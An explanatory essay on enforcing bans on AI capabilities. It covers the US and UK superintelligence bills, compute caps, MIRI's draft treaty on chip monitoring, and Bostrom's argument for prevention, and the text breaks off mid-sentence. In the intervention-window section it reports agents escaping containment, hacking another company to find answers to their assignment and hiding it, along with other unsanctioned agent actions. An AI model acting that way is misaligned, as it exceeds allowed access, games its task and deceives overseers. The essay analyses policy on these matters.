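# Enforcing bans on AI capabilities by detecting and punishing violations

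## What a capability-based ban is and why it relies on punishment

A capability-based ban is a law that prohibits an AI system because of what it can do, regardless of what went into building it or how people use it. Legislators in the United States and Britain announced two such bills in September 2026. Both concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal without government backing, would make developing it a crime.

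Companies make today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on vast amounts of data. Specialised chips adjust a network's internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers don't program the resulting abilities line by line, so they largely find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists. An official can count chips before a training run starts, but can't inspect a capability in advance in any comparable way. A law aimed at capability therefore forbids the result and threatens to punish whoever produces it.

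### Inputs, capabilities, uses and outcomes

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI prohibitions into three kinds by their target. A capability prohibition concerns what a system can do, regardless of use. A use prohibition concerns a particular application, regardless of capability, and an outcome prohibition concerns a specified harmful result, regardless of design or intent. Limits on inputs are a fourth kind, which the paper's classification does not include.

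The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an input limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*: a hard cap, starting at 10^27 FLOP, on the total computation behind any AI output. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a use prohibition against sorting people by biometric data to infer their political opinions. An outcome prohibition might punish a company whenever its AI system blacks out a power grid, no matter how carefully the company built the system.

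The closest enacted law to a capability prohibition is the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program, file or service for generating sexual images of children. The offence carries up to five years in prison and doesn't require anyone to have produced an image. It still depends on purpose, since it covers things made or adapted for creating such images, and may not cover an ordinary image model that merely could create them. The section was not yet in force in July 2026. Banning an ability also makes testing difficult, because someone has to possess the banned thing to test it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to let approved organisations possess these generators and test what the models can do.

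Capability prohibitions are uncommon. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, codes, strategies and draft bills from twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, and found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Ninety address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Ten of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India. About a fifth of the capability prohibitions are in binding law, compared with about half of the use prohibitions. Two fifths of the capability prohibitions name a mechanism for detecting a breach, compared with about half of the use prohibitions. None of the 127 specifies the level of ability at which it takes effect.

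Schwab and colleagues point out that testers can look for a dangerous capability before release, whereas a prohibited use or outcome comes to light only after misconduct or harm. Eleven of the jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI models, yet no prohibition gives any of these bodies the job of watching for breaches. Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions don't say who would detect a breach, and more than half of the others leave the regulated party to monitor itself. Outright bans name a detection mechanism less often than conditional ones, with 27 of the 39 outright bans naming none. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to where the bans appear. Outright bans appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary police work, while conditional bans usually belong to regulatory regimes that already have supervisors.

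The count covers only civilian rules and excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It is based on what the documents provide for, which may differ from what officials do, so it doesn't show how well a capability ban would work if a serious inspectorate enforced it.

### Why a cap on computing power weakens

Computing power is an attractive target for regulation. Aguirre compares it to enriched uranium because it is scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and adds that auditors can count it with little ambiguity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP on similar grounds. But the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers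 find better algorithms and prepare better data.

Researchers track this with a quantity they call effective compute: the training compute actually used, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a cap of *C* operations permits, after *t* years, an effective compute of

*C* × *g*^*t*

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a developer who obeys the cap can train a system that would have needed 243 (3^5) times the legal limit when the law passed. At that rate, if legislators set the cap at a tenth of the largest training run at the time, developers could match that run's result without exceeding the cap after a little over two years, because 3^2.1 is about 10.

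Better hardware makes each operation cheaper but doesn't change what can be trained within a limit set in FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the cost per operation falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a fixed ability by a factor of about three. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching that ability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or roughly 900 over five years, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller buyers. Algorithmic progress alone would have reduced the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to train a given model from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024.

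The value of *g* is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 9 for frontier models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the value is between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets a lower figure, 1.6, by holding the data and model size fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a higher one. It tracks the least compute with which any model reaches a given score, and so measures how little compute newcomers need to match an existing ability.

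| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed cap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | about 10× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 32× to about 7,800× |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3× | 243× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× (range 3–40×) | about 59,000× |
| Epoch AI | 10× (range 2–50×) | 100,000× |
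| MIRI | 60× | about 780 million× |

The five-year column compounds the estimated growth rates, and its bottom rows are better read as a sign of how little anyone knows than as forecasts. The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Gundlach's excludes gains from better data, which Ho suspects make up most of the total. MIRI's figure is most relevant to an ability that some company has already demonstrated, and is a poor guide to when anyone will reach a new one. Ho also reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Epoch AI's earlier estimates.

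A cap on training compute might even slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Ho's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If gains grow with the size of the training run, then much of the measured improvement came from larger runs, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that it would have been far smaller if compute had not increased. However, the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and the headline result extrapolates from them to 10^23.

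However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that capabilities would keep rising even if training compute were fixed, and Ho observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Other methods improve a model after training by using more computation when it answers, and a cap on training alone does not restrict them.

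The speed of the erosion is disputed much more than its direction. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. Aguirre, who wants the cap, accepts that computation may one day become largely irrelevant as a measure, and that governments might then need rules based on risk or capability. That possibility is the main technical reason for drafting a capability ban, which forbids the same ability however little computing it requires. But under such a ban the state can no longer rely on computation, the one quantity it could measure in advance.

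### The stages of a violation and the intervention window

A developer would build a banned system in stages. A team plans it and gathers money, staff and chips. It then trains the model, which acquires the banned ability at some point during training, perhaps without anyone noticing. From then on the developer has the weights, which are files that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run. The developer then deploys the model, often inside the company before the public sees it, and harm would normally come after that.

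A legislature can place the crime at any of these points. The British image-generator offence covers making, possession and supply, and the superintelligence bill from ControlAI has separate offences for developing, deploying and operating. The violation occurs when the banned system exists or work on it breaks the law, and the harm is the damage the system later does. Describing punishment as "after the fact" tends to obscure this difference. A driver who fails a breath test at a checkpoint has committed a violation but hurt nobody, so a court that takes away the licence is acting after the violation but before any harm.

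With AI, the order of events is less dependable. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide it. Schwab and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute count of nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. In these cases the damage occurred during testing, when an examiner would hope to discover a banned ability safely. Governments may also learn of a system late. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* warns that, without a duty to disclose, a government cannot be confident that it knows what abilities AI companies have developed before public release.

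How much this matters depends on the intervention window, the time between a violation and the point after which nobody can stop its harm. Suppose the window lasts *W* days, and the authorities need *D* days to discover the violation and *R* days to act on it. They can prevent the harm if

*D* + *R* < *W*

Police who seize an illegal image generator late still prevent the images it would have made next, so the window stays partly open for as long as the program is in use. Seizing a model does less good once copies of its weights have escaped. Aguirre argues that a capability is exceedingly difficult to roll back once it has spread, and that an expensive system attracts pressure to use it and attempts to steal it. Nobody has measured *W* for superintelligence. MIRI holds that such a system would threaten everyone even before its developer used it internally, which implies a window close to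 zero. Someone who expects early systems to be containable would assume a longer window and have more faith in investigators and courts.

Lawmakers can also lengthen the window by defining the violation to start earlier, at the planning stage or at a precursor capability, a lesser ability that the law treats as a warning of the banned one. The hardest case is an unrecoverable violation, which causes harm that nobody can reverse or compensate for and may leave no one able to punish it.

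Three legal terms describe how a state can enforce a capability-based ban. Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect punishment for it. Incapacitation means preventing an act by taking away a person's or company's means of committing it. Forfeiture is the court-ordered transfer to the state of property used in or produced by a crime, which for AI could include both chips and weights.

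Deterrence has to influence people before they decide to break the law. Incapacitation and forfeiture come after a violation, so they can prevent its harm only if there is time to act before the harm occurs. If there is no such time, a penalty can help only if it has already deterred every developer capable of the violation.

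## The case for making dangerous capabilities a crime

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who presented the British superintelligence bill, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that if anyone builds a superintelligent system with methods like today's, nobody will control it. If he is right, prosecuting people only after the system is finished would be too late. The British and American bills of September 2026 would both make earlier steps a crime, including working towards superintelligence and building or improving the lesser abilities that the drafters expect to lead to it.

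### The British draft

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence as an extinction risk, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel presented it to Parliament on 8 September. The introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, as given in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons, matches ControlAI's May 2026 draft except that it has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". Pinsent Masons also lists curbs on precursors, new offences carrying large fines or imprisonment, and a duty on the government to seek a global ban. All of these are in the May draft, which sets out the offences in detail.

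The draft defines a superintelligent system by what it could do to the British state, not by how it compares with human intelligence. The system must be able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect it: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition would therefore cover a narrow system that could disable the army, but not one that outperformed every living chemist yet couldn't overcome any of these authorities.

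By this definition, a superintelligent system is one that can defeat the people who would enforce the law against it. It may be too late to intervene by the time a system qualifies, so most of the draft's practical effect has to come from offences committed earlier.

For that purpose the draft lists four "precursor skills", and ministers could add more with Parliament's approval. They are:

- breaking into computer systems;
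- manipulating people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm;
- obtaining enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff;
- designing, making or procuring high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people.

In each case, the AI must be able to do the task independently, with people contributing little more than resources or labour at its direction. The draft bans work that materially improves one of these skills, but not models that already have it. A company could therefore keep a model that already hacks well, but would risk prosecution for training a better one.

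A separate offence covers automated AI research, which the draft defines as trying to enable AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. So a laboratory could still have AI write its code and run its experiments if a person approved each material stage in advance. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the research was bringing superintelligence closer, but the maximum penalties are the same as for developing superintelligence.

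The main offence has an intentional and a reckless form. A person commits the intentional form by engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Facilitation includes anything designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so a team that deliberately trained a model to break into networks could face the full penalty even if no superintelligence resulted.

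Recklessness matters because it may be impossible to show that anyone intended an ability discovered only after training. Suppose a company trains a general programming model and then finds that it is far better than its predecessor at breaking into networks. Since the training materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. Ignoring a relevant precaution that ministers had prescribed, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data, would be enough to establish recklessness unless other evidence contradicted it. The court would also consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the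 company had ignored warnings or test results.

Under the presumption, prosecutors don't have to prove how much closer a particular improvement brings anyone to superintelligence, which experts could dispute throughout a trial. But it also resolves that scientific dispute against a defendant who may face life in prison, and the draft doesn't specify whether the defendant could rebut the presumption.

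A person accused of the intentional offence couldn't escape conviction by showing that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a by-product of other research. A safety team that trained a model to hack better in order to study the danger couldn't use that purpose as a defence. When judging recklessness, the court would give credit for extra precautions meant to prevent the development of superintelligence, but not for precautions meant to manage it afterwards. These rules make sense if Sobel is right in telling Parliament that no company or government knows how to keep such a system under control. Someone who thinks control is achievable would see them as punishing the people working on it.

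Individuals face up to life imprisonment. Companies face a maximum fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover for the previous business year, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day, which over a year could add another 5 percent of annual turnover. Conviction also means forfeiting the model and the equipment behind it.

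Liability extends well beyond executives, because the draft treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in the activities behind it, as having committed the offence too. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, that they couldn't reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who worked out what the project was for and stayed on would fail the second test. However, judges would have to consider a defendant's role and seniority in sentencing, which suggests that the longest terms are meant for executives.

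Besides prosecution, the draft provides for inspections, protects whistle-blowers and offers leniency to developers who report accidents. A minister could also order a company, even one that had broken no law, to stop an activity for a renewable period of up to six months if a precursor skill was nearing a level that threatened national security.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed the central definition in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act between announcing it on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. Their first summary covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence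 and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). The definition therefore no longer covers an AI that only matches people at a wide range of work.

Both versions have an alternative test based on danger. In the first, a system also qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later version, as Stan describes it, refers to the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity. This test resembles the British one, since both depend on whether a system could overpower the people who are supposed to govern it.

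The narrower definition matters less because the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, reports that the bill lists six such characteristics and that any one of them makes a system illegal. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

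Reason points out that the sponsors have described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research on smarter AI. If their description is accurate, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already run. In this respect it is harsher than the British draft, which penalises further improvement in a dangerous skill but leaves existing models alone. A British laboratory could also automate research legally by having people approve each stage, whereas the American bill would ban any system able to automate research, however closely people supervised it.

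The range of forbidden acts is also wider. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, even for use inside a company. The British draft has no offence of possessing superintelligence, so it would be hard to apply to someone who stole a model's weights and only stored them. As in the British draft, recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Because it limits inputs, it would weaken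 as algorithms improved, like any fixed cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer using just under 10^25 operations could, after two years, train a system that would have needed about 9 × 10^25 operations at the start.

Combining a compute limit with a capability ban helps prosecutors, because exceeding a numerical limit is much easier to prove than having built a superintelligence. According to the summary of 3 September, anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent either the pause or the ban would face the same maximum penalties. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a software engineer's blog post (Ganglani, 2026), describes this as judicial dissolution, in which a court orders the business to shut down.

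### Why the sponsors want prison

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders argues that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to honour their safety promises and are racing each other instead. It says that Meta and OpenAI each promised last year to stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. It also notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its own agents had escaped containment. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a criminal ban would apply to every company in the country at once. According to Roll Call, Casar, another of the bill's sponsors, objects that no other industry sets its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

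A criminal ban is also easier to enforce when it applies to only a few large companies. Most criminal law has to deter large numbers of unknown people, and some of them always offend. A ban on superintelligence might have to deter only the leaders of a few well-known companies with huge data centres and thousands of employees. Sanders's office describes the industry as "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The authorities could warn these people individually, watch them closely and know whom to arrest. A law aimed at ten companies might conceivably deter them all, whereas a law that deters 99 percent of a million potential offenders still leaves ten thousand. This is a considerable advantage if even one violation could be impossible to recover from.

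How long this advantage would last depends on costs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the cost of reproducing an ability someone has already achieved falls 3.9-fold each year. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17 million in three years. The first developer to reach superintelligence may well still be one of the few giants, but many more developers could copy it later. The argument from few developers is therefore strongest for preventing the first violation, and it favours passing the law soon. It is also stronger in the United States, home to many of the leading developers, than in Britain.

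Ganglani argues that people at these few companies should face prison, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The European Union's AI Act caps its fines at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and a company that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than that could set the money aside. Raising the cap to 10 percent, as ControlAI proposes, doesn't solve this, because a fine of a tenth of a year's turnover can't outweigh an expected gain of several years' turnover, even if the company is certain to be caught. Shareholders also bear much of the cost of a fine, and they may not be the people who decided to break the law.

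A company can't serve a prison sentence for the person who gave the order. Of the two bills, the British draft caps company fines and relies on the threat of life imprisonment for individuals. The American bill sets a lower maximum sentence for individuals but would also end the company, so investors could lose their whole investment. This would stop companies from paying a fine and keeping the profits, although people will fear the sentence only if it seems likely.

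Making the work a crime could also stop a project without any prosecutions, if enough of the people the project depends on refused to take part. Even a chief executive who is willing to risk prison can't train a leading model without engineers, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and financiers. Under the British rule on individual liability, every engineer who understood the project would have a personal reason to leave. The American bill would make funding a banned system a crime in itself. Lenders and insurers usually want a business to be lawful, and a firm that a court might dissolve is a poor risk for both.

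This is a prediction, since no leading AI developer has yet had to operate under such a law. Part of the workforce might welcome one. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity. But people who endorse such a bill are probably the least willing to join an illegal project, so the endorsements are little evidence of what colleagues who believe in the work would do. A company would need only enough of those colleagues to staff the project.

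Criminal law routinely punishes people before anyone has been hurt. Possession offences cover having a dangerous thing, such as explosives without a licence. Endangerment offences, such as drunk driving, cover conduct that creates a risk. The American ban on possessing certain AI systems is a possession offence, as is Britain's new offence of possessing a generator of child sexual abuse images. ControlAI's reckless form of the development offence resembles an endangerment offence, because it depends on whether the defendant took an unreasonable risk.

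In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Casar says the bill is "directly modeled" on the law on nuclear weapons. By Casar's account, individuals who try to develop a nuclear weapon face up to 20 years in prison under existing rules, and a corporation that does so can be shut down. Nobody thinks prosecutors should have to wait for a private bomb to explode. Casar also cites statements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons or pandemics. The argument is that if they believe this, they have little ground for objecting to comparable penalties.

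The comparison is strongest for a system that could overpower a government, since a private company has no more business owning one than it has a legitimate use for a nuclear weapon. It is weaker for precursor abilities, which most prosecutions would probably concern. Explosives and bomb components are physical objects that a laboratory can identify, while a model that can accelerate AI research or find weaknesses in software may also be a valuable product, and the same skill can serve an attacker or a defender. The law also restricts bomb ingredients that have innocent uses, as supporters can point out, but it usually does so through licences, whereas the American bill would ban precursor systems outright.

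### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The British government won't support Sobel's bill, which it doesn't consider the "right approach". Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government is instead exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Without government support, the bill has little chance of passing, because Parliament gives very little time to bills from individual members. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue.

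Sobel's own aims are partly of this kind. In PoliticsHome, Sobel accepts that the bill alone may not produce an international agreement, but hopes it will force the government to confront the danger before Britain chairs the G20 next year. Sobel also cites a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a broader position than support for this bill or its life sentences.

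Fortune considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled US Congress. The week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so he sees what the bill would forbid as a prize. Some groups that worry about superintelligence are also hesitant to back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

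The bill has more influence inside the Democratic Party. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress consider a ban a top priority for both legislators and the party's potential presidential candidates. Attention has since shifted to a narrower target, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a temporary ban on it as part of a wider bill.

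In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" on the same subject in the new Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Such a law would affect work already under way. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. When asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

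## The case for controlling inputs first and punishing second

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban on superintelligence would give criminal penalties only a minor role in enforcing it. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, devotes most of its text to locating, moving and monitoring computer chips. Domestic penalties for researchers take up one paragraph of Article IX, and each country would decide how severe to make them. The team wants to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, and a conviction would usually come too late to do that.

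### Thresholds and chips

The draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join. The two governments would form an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and maintain the technical rules. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training runs as large as some that companies had already carried out. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, but runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For these larger runs, the developer would have to submit its code, open its data to supervised inspection, and use only techniques on an approved list.

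A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded the main ceiling, and many had public weights. No government could recall every copy of those weights, but one that controlled the hardware could prevent people from improving the models much.

A developer with hidden chips could ignore all these limits. Each country would therefore have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a secret cluster just under the limit would therefore take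 a long time to break the main rule.

Inspectors would have little trouble finding a site with 100,000 chips, because of its size and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track. In the conference talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them.

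Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing, since the treaty would let people keep running existing models (inference). One proposed method is to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates, so slow connections would make large training runs very inefficient. They would still allow inference, since groups of chips that answer users' questions have little to send each other. Scher describes this research as early-stage, and developers might defeat the method by getting better at training across many sites. If inspectors couldn't verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

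### Penalties and protective actions

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each restricted activity either as controlled, meaning officials monitor it, or as prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

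Article IX would require each country to give an agency the job of penalising violations, with penalties that are proportionate and severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues don't propose specific penalties, but they mention the fines and imprisonment that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set for disclosing nuclear secrets, and suggest in a footnote that states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The agency would also keep in touch with researchers in related fields and run a secure channel for anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident.

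To check that countries enforce the research ban, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Research Restriction Verification*, an alternative text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have officials monitor researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think such tracking may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also see a use for rewards. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and AI researchers who lost their jobs under the treaty might need something similar.

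Article XII targets governments as well as companies. It allows a member state to take "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of its rules. Except in an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The precedents in the draft include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

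This is incapacitation, in the terms used for domestic law. A state wouldn't have to prove that the project's system was superintelligent, or even close, because the treaty presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The British bill's presumption of risk spares prosecutors a similar argument, but the treaty's presumption depends on a count of operations, which is easier to establish than the improvement in a skill that triggers the bill's. The safeguard against abuse looks weak because the Executive Council, which would review each protective action, decides by consensus. It could hardly condemn an American or Chinese strike without the consent of the government that ordered it.

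### Why physical controls come first

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do. They use computing power as a substitute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Waiting until after training to learn what a model can do would make enforcement harder. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to police the use of AI as well as its training, which requires more intrusive controls.

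Earlier arms-control treaties could survive some failures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. The MIRI draft requires that no one build superintelligence even once. That standard is stricter than the one for criminal laws, which can succeed even though some people break them.

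According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (May 2026), software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the draft works mainly through hardware, whose supply chain has a few bottlenecks. Chips gathered in known places are also easier to disable. A government that expects others to shut down its project has less reason to start, an effect known as deterrence by denial. This could deter people who would accept a penalty in exchange for a superintelligence. Scher thinks a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its makers' interests, would kill its makers too. Anyone who agrees has no motive to build one, so the treaty has to restrain people who disagree and expect an enormous reward.

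In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre puts controls on computation first because they are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. Aguirre separates AI developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from those they need only manage. Managing can tolerate grey areas, but a prohibition needs crisp definitions and hard limits that are "as unambiguous as possible". Such limits are difficult to set on the abilities of complex software but easier to set on a number of operations. Aguirre would therefore cap the speed at which an AI system runs, initially at 10^20 operations per second, and the total computation behind its output.

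The chips could enforce part of this. Each can hold a secret cryptographic key, which would let a regulator license a small amount of computation at a time and stop a model by withholding the next licence. The key also helps to locate the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server's request with a signed message within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A company willing to risk prison would still have to defeat the hardware. Keep the Future Human also includes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, with personal criminal liability in some cases, but doesn't treat liability as the right way to prevent large-scale harm.

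A precise limit makes a violation easy to prove, but it can be set at the wrong level, and it doesn't show that systems below it are safe. Aguirre's starting cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, although the two count slightly different things. Aguirre's cap was above any system trained when he proposed it, while MIRI's was below the leading models of its time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full treaty text on the book's website, describes its thresholds as guesses.

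MIRI's plan also creates a weaker physical barrier than it could. A government that broke the treaty would already have chips and could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, an offender might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they wanted to preserve the benefits of existing AI, so the plan depends on good inspections and a willingness to use force.

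### Bostrom's argument for prevention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Every state would outlaw this and punish it harshly, but Bostrom argues that cities would be destroyed anyway.

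Punishment cannot deter everyone, because human motives vary. For almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, delusion, curiosity or a wish to extort money. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. The threat of punishment would not stop them even if they were certain to be caught.

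How much this matters depends on how many people have the means. If each of *N* capable people independently has a probability *p* of acting, the probability that at least one does so is

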